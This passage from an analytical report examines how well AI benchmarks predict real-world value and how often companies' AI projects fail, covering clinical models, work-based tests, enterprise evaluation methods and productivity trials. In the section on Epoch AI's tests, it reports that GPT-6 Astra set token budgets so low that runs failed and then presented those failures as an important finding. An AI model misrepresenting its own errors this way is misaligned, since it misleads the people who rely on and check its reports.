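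In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

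Even that figure overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already recognised many of those cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, so its alerts could have given doctors useful new information in about one of every 38 of those stays. An accuracy score counts all correct warnings equally, including those that arrive after treatment has begun. The health news site STAT later reported that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which is a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

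Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. If so, a hospital could not expect the published accuracy from the product as delivered. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data first.

In the other case, the model was accurate but the clinics could not easily use it. Google built a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In earlier tests, it correctly identified more than 90% of the patients with the disease and more than 90% of those without it. Beede and colleagues watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020).

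In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken, so the photographs came out badly. The system told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some patients could not easily travel. Slow internet connections added delays. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200.

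The Thai programme improved. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine sites in the national screening programme, the system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and raised about as many false alarms. The original test scores roughly predicted how accurate the system could be in Thailand, but relying on them would have misled people about how soon and how smoothly clinics could use it.

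Today's general-purpose models could avoid some of these problems. A model could read a doctor's notes to see whether the doctor already suspected sepsis, or tell a nurse how to take a better photograph. But it could not darken the room for the photograph, and the hospital would still have to decide how many false alarms its staff can handle.

### Tests closer to real work

Since 2025, several groups have built tests from paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GDPval in 2025, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design, and each took a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Late in 2025, they rated the best models' work as good as the expert's or better in just under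 half of comparisons.

The models were also roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than the experts, but that comparison leaves out checking. Suppose a model finishes a seven-hour task in minutes, an expert takes an hour to check the result, and the expert has to redo the task 52% of the time. The expert then spends 1 + 0.52 × 7 hours per task on average, or about 4.6. That makes the work about 1.5 times as fast, which is still a useful gain. If only 14% of tasks needed redoing, the work would be about 3.5 times as fast, so better models bring larger gains once most of their work is acceptable.

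GDPval also gives the model a complete brief and all the files, so it doesn't test the first two requirements in the table. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls this kind of test a fundamentally flawed way to predict automation. Models matched the experts soon after the test came out, yet AI's economic effects remained small. The criticism is fair if people read the score as a forecast, but even a perfect forecast would need more than a few months to come true.

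A high score can also become less informative with age. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a simple model in which a task is most informative about AI systems when its difficulty is close to what the best ones can do, and becomes less informative as more of its content leaks into training data. If two systems both solve 90 of 100 tasks with ease, only the other ten can show which is better.

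Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tests and training data to AI developers, extended GDPval with tasks that developers have not seen. All five models it lists scored lower on the extended version.

| Model | Original tasks | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

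Fable 5 went from last to first on the new tasks. If those tasks were only harder, every model's score should have dropped, but the ranking should have stayed roughly the same. The change could mean that the other developers had tuned their models to the original tasks, or that the new tasks suit Fable 5. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests become less useful over time.

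The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In one project, a client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Human judges open the agent's files and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them in place of the professional's.

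When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Progress was fast, but the best agent still failed on more than four in five projects.

The average project was worth about $600, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. A client who tries the agent first, and hires a person if it fails, avoids the $600 fee 15.8% of the time, which saves about $95 in fees per project on average. Even if checking the work were free, a client who spent the full $150 on each attempt would lose money, and would need a 25% success rate to break even. This is a rough estimate and could be too high or too low, because attempts that did not reach the limit cost less and the successful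 projects may have been cheaper than average.

The agents succeeded as often or slightly more often on projects that had taken people longer. This is another reason to doubt that the reliability arithmetic holds generally, since an 11-hour project should contain many more steps than a one-hour project. An agent's ability to do the particular kind of work seems to have mattered more than the project's length.

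Checking projects is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but it accepted far too many projects from newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to see this, and AI agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to trust one.

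Programmers can check code automatically by running a set of tests on it. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much such tests miss. It gave 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to add to the project without changes. The code that passed often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was untidy. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix it, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task by hand.

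That model is now old, and 18 tasks is a small sample. In a larger follow-up in March 2026, METR asked people who maintain such projects to review code by newer models that had passed the tests in a popular benchmark. They would have rejected about half of it, after adjusting for how often they reject human-written code. So the gap had narrowed but was still large.

Other tests give agents some of the missing access to business software. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, puts agents into working enterprise systems and gives them multi-step jobs in areas such as HR and customer service. It grades the final state of the databases, so an agent gets no credit for claiming to have done the job. In July, Fable 5 led with 51%. AutomationBench is similar, with a small simulated company and 47 simulated apps, according to the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* from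 Zapier, which sells automation software. The best model on its HR tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 43%. But Zapier creates a fresh company for each task, while a real company has records with years of duplicate customers and half-finished corrections, and its staff use workarounds that appear in no database.

Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own work goes furthest in letting the employer set the standard. Six models attempted 11 tasks and had to gather context for themselves (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They did better on well-defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. Even with many samples of Epoch AI's charts, Fable 5.1 produced a chart that was too cluttered to read easily.

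A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows why checking such work can take an expert. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget, the limit on how much text a model can process or write, so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

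Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were among the models that fell short in the November round, even though they had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is good evidence that a high general score does not yet mean a model can replace a researcher or designer at Epoch AI. It is weak evidence about other jobs because it comes from only 11 tasks at one small employer.

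The tasks a test should contain depend on what people want to predict. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval's selection of fields by their share of the economy, arguing that AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. Their test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but the test would be a poor guide to what a city council might gain from AI.

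### When scores are too low

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. A tester may write poor instructions, withhold tools that any worker would have, or stop the model too early. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. The critic helped because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. These changes were introduced at the same time as newer models, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may be due to the better set-up, in which case the early scores were too low.

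GDPval can also understate how useful a model is. A report that comes second to an expert's may still be good enough to use. The model also had to work from the original brief, whereas an employee can ask what an unclear request means. Some of the faults METR found, such as missing documentation, might disappear if the agent's instructions included the project's rules.

Errors in a test can raise or lower its scores. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. In METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

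However, a better set-up raises deployed value only if the buyer uses it. An office worker who types one sentence into a chatbot doesn't benefit from a critic agent and 24 hours of computing time. Careful testing can therefore widen the gap between measured capability and deployed value, because it measures capability that ordinary users don't get.

### Testing inside the organisation

No public test can include one firm's records, rules and staff. Ali and colleagues, who work at Citigroup, Ernst & Young and NVIDIA, propose that each organisation run its own tests. Their method, EnterpriseVal, tests a whole workflow, meaning the model, its instructions, data sources and tools, and the people who review its work. The organisation decides beforehand what results would justify going ahead, then keeps every part of the workflow fixed during the test. If it later changes any part, including the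 model, it has to test again.

The amount of testing depends on how freely the system acts and how much harm it could do. Autonomy scores run from 0 to 4 and consequence scores from 1 to 4. The required testing level is the average of the two scores, rounded up. A tool that only drafts credit memos scores 1 for autonomy and 3 for consequences, so it needs level 2 testing, which includes repeated runs and a check that human graders agree.

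EnterpriseVal also offers a way to keep grading affordable. An AI judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the organisation uses the difference to correct the total:

corrected score = AI judge's score on everything − (AI judge's score on the sample − human score on the sample)

Suppose the AI judge accepts 18% of 1,000 outputs. In a random sample of 100, it accepts 18 and people accept 6. Its acceptance rate is 12 percentage points too high, so the corrected score is 6%. With this correction, a judge as lenient as the one in the Remote Labor Index would distort the score little, as long as people grade enough of the newest model's work.

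The most valuable part of the proposal is probably the reviewer catch rate. Testers plant errors in the AI's work and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose a bank produces 1,000 memos a year and AI saves $160 of staff time on each, or $160,000 in total. Fifty drafts contain a serious error, and each error the reviewers miss costs $10,000. With the same model and the same benchmark score, the bank gains $60,000 if reviewers catch 80% of the errors and miss ten, but loses $40,000 if they catch 60% and miss twenty.

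Evidence that the method works is still limited. Ali and colleagues tried parts of it on three workflows at a global bank. In the best model's credit memos, 1.6% of sentences were unsupported, against a limit of 5%. In another workflow, which converted procedure documents, the time analysts spent refining each document fell from 27.4 hours to 2.9. But the 27.4 hours was an estimate, and under the method's rules an estimated baseline can be used to choose projects but not to claim value. To validate the method, someone would have to show that workflows that pass later deliver value more often than those that fail.

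After an organisation deploys a system, it can study the usage records. Ordinary dashboards reveal little. Microsoft's, for example, counts anyone who used its Copilot assistant once in 28 days as active. In *Adoption Telemetry*, Young (2026) proposes sorting groups of staff into five stages, from noticing a tool to relying on it in their regular work, so that managers can see where progress stops. Young cites workplace monitoring data in which 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their work.

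The thresholds between Young's stages are proposals that have so far been tested only on artificial data. Usage is also a poor measure of value. An agent that processes invoices overnight may save a lot of money even though hardly anyone opens it, while staff may spend hours in a chatbot because its answers need so much correction. Incentives also affect usage, as they did with Lotus Notes. If managers start to reward AI use, people will use it more whether or not it helps.

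A field trial measures the gain more directly. The pump manufacturer could pick half its depots at random to receive the agent now, give it to the others a year later, and compare late deliveries, costs and errors. It should assign whole depots because a trial of individual workers would miss changes in how people divide the work, which may cause much of the benefit or trouble.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a faster study design. METR randomly assigned people one of two models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two models rather than working with and without AI. It measured what people and a model achieve together, which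 few benchmarks do, but it did not test whether an employer would gain from the faster program.

The pace of AI progress is a serious problem for field trials. The ERP studies suggest that a firm may need up to a year to get past its early difficulties, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months. By the time a trial has run long enough to cover those difficulties, the firm will probably have replaced the model it tested. The firm could keep the trial running and upgrade the model as new ones come out. It would then learn whether its overall approach to adopting AI is worthwhile, but not how much each model contributed.

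## Are companies' AI projects failing at the same rate?

People often cite failure rates of 95%, 80% and 42% for companies' AI projects. Like the Standish Group's figures, each rate depends on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as success. People have also repeated the AI rates with the wrong sample, source or date.

### The 95% figure

The highest failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), in which Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They did the research for NANDA, an MIT project that builds technology for AI agents to work together. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

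The 95% is based on a chart of AI tools made for a particular task, such as reviewing contracts. 60% of the organisations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

Out of every 100 organisations, 40 never looked into a task-specific tool and another 40 looked but did not run a pilot, so 80 had no project that could fail. Of the 20 that ran a pilot, 5 succeeded, which is a failure rate of 75%.

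Even the 75% is based on very few cases. Challapally and colleagues say the figures come from individual interviews and that sample sizes vary. If all 52 organisations answered, about ten had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. If the organisations had been chosen at random, three successes out of 52 would mean the true share of organisations that succeed could plausibly be between about 1% and 16%. The researchers did not choose them at random, so the uncertainty is greater still.

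They also describe the 5% variously as the share of pilots "extracting millions in value", the share of tools that reach production, and the share of large companies that use AI tools in their workflows at scale. A tool that saves a company $200,000 a year could meet the chart's definition of success but not the "millions in value" description.

Challapally and colleagues measured returns six months after the pilot and acknowledge that this may be too soon. Large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use. ERP systems would have done badly on the same test, because their benefits took an average of 31 months to begin.

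General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better. In the same chart, 50% of organisations had piloted one and 40% had implemented one, which is four in five of those that tried. Challapally and colleagues think chatbots mostly help individuals rather than increase profits. But some of that help replaces what a failed project was supposed to provide. A lawyer told them that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool that proved disappointing, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could guide it until she got what she needed.

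The researchers have a stake in their diagnosis. They blame the failures mainly on tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to a company's work. They recommend agents that do, and they list NANDA among the technologies they say will determine which vendors can help.

Others have repeated the 95% figure but cited a larger sample than the published report gives. Fortune (2025) reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) used nearly the same numbers. Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, also describes six stages that an AI project must pass, and says that moderate losses at each stage reproduce the low success rate. This match adds no evidence, because the losses are illustrative and any six stages that each let 61% of projects through would leave about 5% at the end.

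### Is that unusual for an IT project?

In *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, the software blogger Goedecke (2025) argues that the 95% figure is not worrying, because ordinary IT projects fail about as often. He cites failure rates of 84% for IT transformations and, from Standish, 61% for all projects and 98% for large, complex ones. He also points out that nobody dismisses databases as hype when a database project fails.

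The comparison is reasonable, but the rates measure different things. Goedecke considers Standish's definition of success close enough to NANDA's to compare them. Standish asked whether a project was on time, on budget and satisfactory, while NANDA's Challapally and colleagues asked whether it had a marked effect on productivity or profit. The 61% rate must also include projects that went into use late, over budget or with unsatisfactory results, because Standish put outright failures at only 19% in 2015.

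Suppose the imaginary pump manufacturer buys an AI tool for checking invoices. It arrives three months late and costs 40% more than planned, but it saves $300,000 a year. A second tool arrives on time and on budget, and the staff like it, but output and profit stay the same. Only the first project succeeds by NANDA's definition, and only the second succeeds by Standish's.

Goedecke also noticed that the 95% includes organisations that never tried. He puts the success rate at 8.3%, or 5 of the 60 that investigated a tool. He suspects that some of the 60 never decided to go ahead, and leaving those out would raise the rate further. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, 25% succeeded, which is close to the 29% that Standish reported for 2015 under its newer definition. This may be a coincidence, because the definitions differ so much.

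His argument about time is stronger. According to figures he cites, the average IT project takes 2.4 years in the private sector and 3.9 in the public sector. The first AI model he considers cheap, useful and reliable came out in May 2024, only 13 months before Challapally and colleagues finished their research. He also groups AI projects with Standish's large, complex ones because the technology is new, which is less convincing. A $50,000 contract tool is a small project, and small projects had the best success rates in Standish's data.

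The 95% figure therefore gives no reason to believe that AI projects do worse than other IT projects, but Goedecke's comparison does not show that they do equally well.

### The 80% figure

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND published *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*. As ITPro reported, RAND cited other research suggesting that as many as 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other technology projects. People often credit the 80% figure to RAND, but RAND did not measure it.

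The same two claims had already appeared in a Harvard Business Review article, *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* (Bojinov, 2023), which said that "some estimates" put the failure rate as high as 80%, almost double the rate for corporate IT projects a decade earlier. *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022) mentioned recent surveys in which business leaders put the rate between 83% and 92%. Kahn did not name the surveys, and the article is mostly an interview with the head of a company that sells AI software. RAND's figure could have come from either article, but neither is good evidence for it.

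A similar claim, that 85% of AI projects fail, may have started as a misreading. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces it to a 2018 press release in which the research firm Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias. A project can give some wrong answers without failing.

The 80% figure has since appeared in a more precise form on the business website MyBusinessFuture, which credits RAND with a 2025 finding that 80.3% of companies' AI projects fail to deliver their business value. RAND's 2024 study could not have produced such a number, because it consisted of interviews with 65 AI specialists about why projects fail.

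RAND's interviews are more useful than the 80% figure. RAND sorted the causes of failure described by people in industry into five groups: decisions by leaders, problems that began with technical staff, poor data, too little spending on infrastructure, and technology that was not ready. Many leaders were unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring and cleaning their organisation's data. RAND advises leaders to commit each team to one problem for at least a year. However, the interviewees were data scientists and engineers, who may have been more willing to blame their managers than themselves.

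### Abandoned pilots

The 42% comes from a much larger sample. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) draws on a survey of 1,006 people, whom it describes as mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. Respondents whose organisations had AI in use or in a proof of concept (an early trial of whether an idea works) estimated what percentage of these trials their organisation abandoned before production. By these estimates, the share of companies that abandoned more than half rose from 17% to 42% in a year.

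S&P Global ran the two surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, although CIO Dive (2025) reported the results as a rise from 2024 to 2025. The 42% therefore describes projects that used models now at least two years old.

The 42% is a share of companies, not of projects. The average company scrapped 46% of its trials, but this average is not quite a failure rate for projects either, because it weights small and large programmes equally. If one company drops both of its trials and another drops 10 out of 50, the average of their rates is 60%, although together they dropped only 23% of their trials.

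The share of companies with generative AI in production also rose between the two surveys, from 41% to 60%, well above the 47% companies had forecast. Both changes make sense if companies were trying many more ideas than before.

Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* found a similar rate, with companies abandoning at least half of their generative AI projects after the proof of concept because of poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value.

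Companies run trials to find out which ideas to drop, so it is harsh to call every abandoned trial a failure. A company that scraps five out of ten $50,000 trials has spent $250,000 on those five, less than 2% of what a typical ERP installation cost in the 1990s. The scrapped trials are poor value only if the company learns nothing from them or keeps repeating the same mistake.

S&P Global's survey found mixed results for the AI that companies did use. About three-quarters of respondents reported a positive effect on revenue growth (76%) and on managing costs (74%), though both shares had fallen by five percentage points in a year. Among those using generative AI, 46% saw no "strong positive impact" on any of seven objectives, while 19% saw one on most of them.

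### Use and profit

The McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues is more recent than NANDA's and set a lower bar for success, since any contribution to operating profit counted. The 63% of respondents who reported none should not be counted as failures, because some of their companies may have gains too small or scattered to trace to profit.

Many companies have no AI project. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. S&P Global's 60% is much higher than the national share because it covers only organisations that were already investing in AI. Findings from these organisations may not apply to businesses that haven't started.

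Many employees also use AI too rarely for it to change a company's results. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. Challapally and colleagues found that employees at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work. The two findings are compatible because a company can have a few regular users among many employees who rarely use AI.

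### What successful projects had in common

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) covers 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations. Each system had to be in regular use, with staff relying on it for at least three months, and have clear business results. The researchers interviewed executives and project leaders for about an hour per case and also used company documents.

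When they asked what had been hardest to fix, 77% of the answers concerned managing change, data quality or redesigning processes. One logistics company, for example, received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and phone. Seven full-time employees matched them to templates and entered them in the ERP system. Before AI could take over, the company had to clean up about 750 templates, most of them repetitive. Its experts checked thousands of the AI's results and explained each mistake, in addition to their normal work. The company's president reviewed progress every week.

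In 61% of the cases, the organisation had already had at least one failed AI project. The failure rate for projects can therefore be higher than the failure rate for companies. If 100 companies each fail once and then succeed, half of their projects fail, but every company ends up with a working system. The first attempt still costs money, though, and Pereira and colleagues warn that this cost seldom appears in the accounts of the second.

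They also found a median productivity gain of 71% where AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed only the exceptions, compared with 30% where people had to approve the AI's output. They acknowledge that the tasks may have differed. Companies probably let AI work alone on the tasks it does best, so removing the approval step elsewhere might only let more mistakes through.

Because the sample contains no final failures, it cannot show which practices lead to success. Presidents may also have held weekly reviews of projects that failed. The selection especially weakens the researchers' claim that the difference between good and bad outcomes "was never the AI model". They chose only deployments that worked, which excluded any project that failed because its model was not good enough. Even among the successes, companies considered models fully interchangeable in only 42% of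 cases.

### More often, less often or about the same?

| Source | Sample | What counted | Result | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | 52 organisations interviewed, 153 leaders surveyed | Marked, sustained effect on productivity or profit | 5% of organisations, or 25% of those that ran a pilot | NANDA develops the kind of technology they recommend |
| RAND | 65 AI specialists interviewed | No measure of its own | Five groups of causes; the 80% comes from elsewhere | No obvious commercial interest |
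| S&P Global | 1,006 professionals surveyed in late 2024 | Trials abandoned before production | 46% at the average company | Sells market research |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | McKinsey's survey in May and June 2026 | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% of respondents | McKinsey advises companies on AI |
| Pereira and colleagues | 51 deployments at 41 organisations | In regular use with measurable value | All succeeded, by design; 61% followed an earlier failure | Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that measures AI's benefits |

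Companies seem to abandon AI projects more often than they cancelled earlier software projects. S&P Global and Gartner put the share at about half, while the highest cancellation rate Standish reported was 40%, for 1996. But the AI figures include early trials that cost little, whereas a typical ERP project had a signed contract and a large budget. The higher rate may only mean that companies now test ideas they would once have rejected without a trial.

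None of these sources gives a failure rate for AI projects in general that is comparable to Standish's. The closest is an April 2026 Gartner study of AI in IT infrastructure and operations, summarised by MyBusinessFuture. Only 28% of those projects delivered the promised return, and one in five failed outright. Standish's figures for all software projects in 2020 were 31% successful and 19% failed. The definitions differ here too, and IT departments should find it easier than most departments to install new software.

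Once a company has committed to them, AI projects probably disappoint about as often as earlier software projects did, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a somewhat better or worse rate. None of these studies compares projects' costs with their original estimates, so they cannot show whether AI projects also have a fat tail of extreme overruns.

### Do the causes match?

The reported causes match those of earlier IT failures more closely than the failure rates do. Bojinov helped launch an AI tool for data analysis at LinkedIn. In early experiments it cut analysis time from days to a few hours, but after the launch hardly anyone used it. The intended users did not understand how it worked or know who would be at fault if it gave a wrong answer. Like the consultants with Lotus Notes, they had little reason to change their habits.

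Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a study in which three researchers followed AI projects at a multinational fashion company for four years and traced the problems to early dealings between the developers and other employees. UQ Business School's *Question the hype* describes a review of articles and podcasts about failed projects. In most of the projects, the data science had worked well enough, but the company had chosen the wrong problem, kept its data in the wrong places or underestimated how hard it would be to put a model into use. Most of these difficulties resemble those of a hospital installing ERP in the 1990s.

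S&P Global found that companies with above-average failure rates were 36% more likely than respondents overall to report staff resistance as a concern. The resistance may have come first, or staff may have started resisting AI after watching several projects fail. Most of the other evidence has the same weakness as the old lists of success factors, because it comes from people explaining their own projects afterwards.

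Accuracy is the main difference. In S&P Global's survey, 29% of respondents named confidence in AI's accuracy as a challenge, tying it with budgets for first place, just ahead of staff resistance at 28%. In a survey by Challapally and colleagues, respondents ranked the quality of AI output second among the barriers to wider use, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. An ERP system could give a wrong stock figure because a clerk had entered the wrong number, but an AI tool might misread a clear invoice, so the buyer has to pay someone to check its work. Better models should reduce that cost even at companies that change nothing else.

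## What do experiments, employment and productivity data show about AI's effects so far?

Most figures on companies' AI projects come from asking people how they went. Other researchers have timed people working with and without AI, tracked firms that adopted it, and looked for changes in payroll records. Some workers gain a lot from AI, but the gains shrink or disappear in data on firms, pay and national output.

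Careful studies take a year or more, so most of them tested AI that is now well behind the best models.

### Customer support

Some of the best evidence of a gain from AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant that suggested replies. It was based on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. Because agents got the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

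Customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices resolved 34% more, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which summarises this research. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly, probably because the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top agents work.

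A staggered introduction provides weaker evidence than a random one, because the agents who got the assistant first may have differed from the others. Customer support may also be an unusually favourable case, because another customer is usually waiting and an agent who finishes early starts on the next problem straight away. In most office jobs, saved time leads less reliably to more finished work.

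### Software developers

Trials with software developers have produced much more varied results. In an early, often-cited trial, GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server, according to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026). In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task like those they do at work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company.

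METR has run two trials in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, and METR (2026) reports the second.

| Trial | Developers | AI tools | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 95 | GitHub Copilot | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 | Google's internal tools, summer 2024 | About 21% less time, with a wide margin of error |
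| Three companies | 4,867 | Coding assistants | 26% more output, mostly from junior developers |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 | Mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time (range: 2% to 39% more) |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 10 | Latest tools from August 2025, including agents such as Claude Code | 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) |
| METR's second trial, new developers | 47 | The same | 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more) |

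Becker and colleagues argue that the early trials probably overstated how much AI helps developers. Writing a simple web server, the task in one trial, is unlike most programming work, and the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. Measuring output can also inflate the results, because developers can split one job into several or write longer code that does the same thing.

Becker and colleagues had developers list 246 real tasks in advance, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Experts' forecasts were no better, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

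The slowdown may not apply to many other people. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they already knew the code well. The projects also had very high standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, before the trial. The range of 2% to 39% means the true slowdown could have been tiny. The mistaken beliefs are probably the more important result, because much of the other evidence on AI relies on people judging their own productivity.

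Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which created a different problem for METR's second trial. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several agents at once while working on something else, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

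Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut her total time by 66%, from 56 hours to 19.2. If she kept the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving would be 5%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

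The 66% could also be misleading. Without AI, the developer might have decided that neither long task was worth 20 hours and skipped both. AI would then have let her do more, but it would not have saved her 36 hours that she would otherwise have spent.

Reliable comparisons of working with and without the newest agents are still missing. METR's more recent pilot with Fable 5 doesn't provide one because everyone in it used AI.

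### Speed, value and bottlenecks

Technical workers report that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the medians for value were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR suggests that people take on extra, less valuable tasks because AI makes them easy. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days without AI, even though the project hardly needed one.

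Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and heavy users of AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also reviewed the public work of two people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more and concluded that both had overstated them. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down. The two groups were different, but the contrast is still a reason to be cautious about the reported gains.

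Some of the gain can also be lost when work passes between employees. According to *Vibe Coding*'s summary of the annual DORA survey, by 2024 most people expected AI to make individual developers more productive, but software organisations were delivering less and their software was becoming less stable. This does not prove that AI caused the decline.

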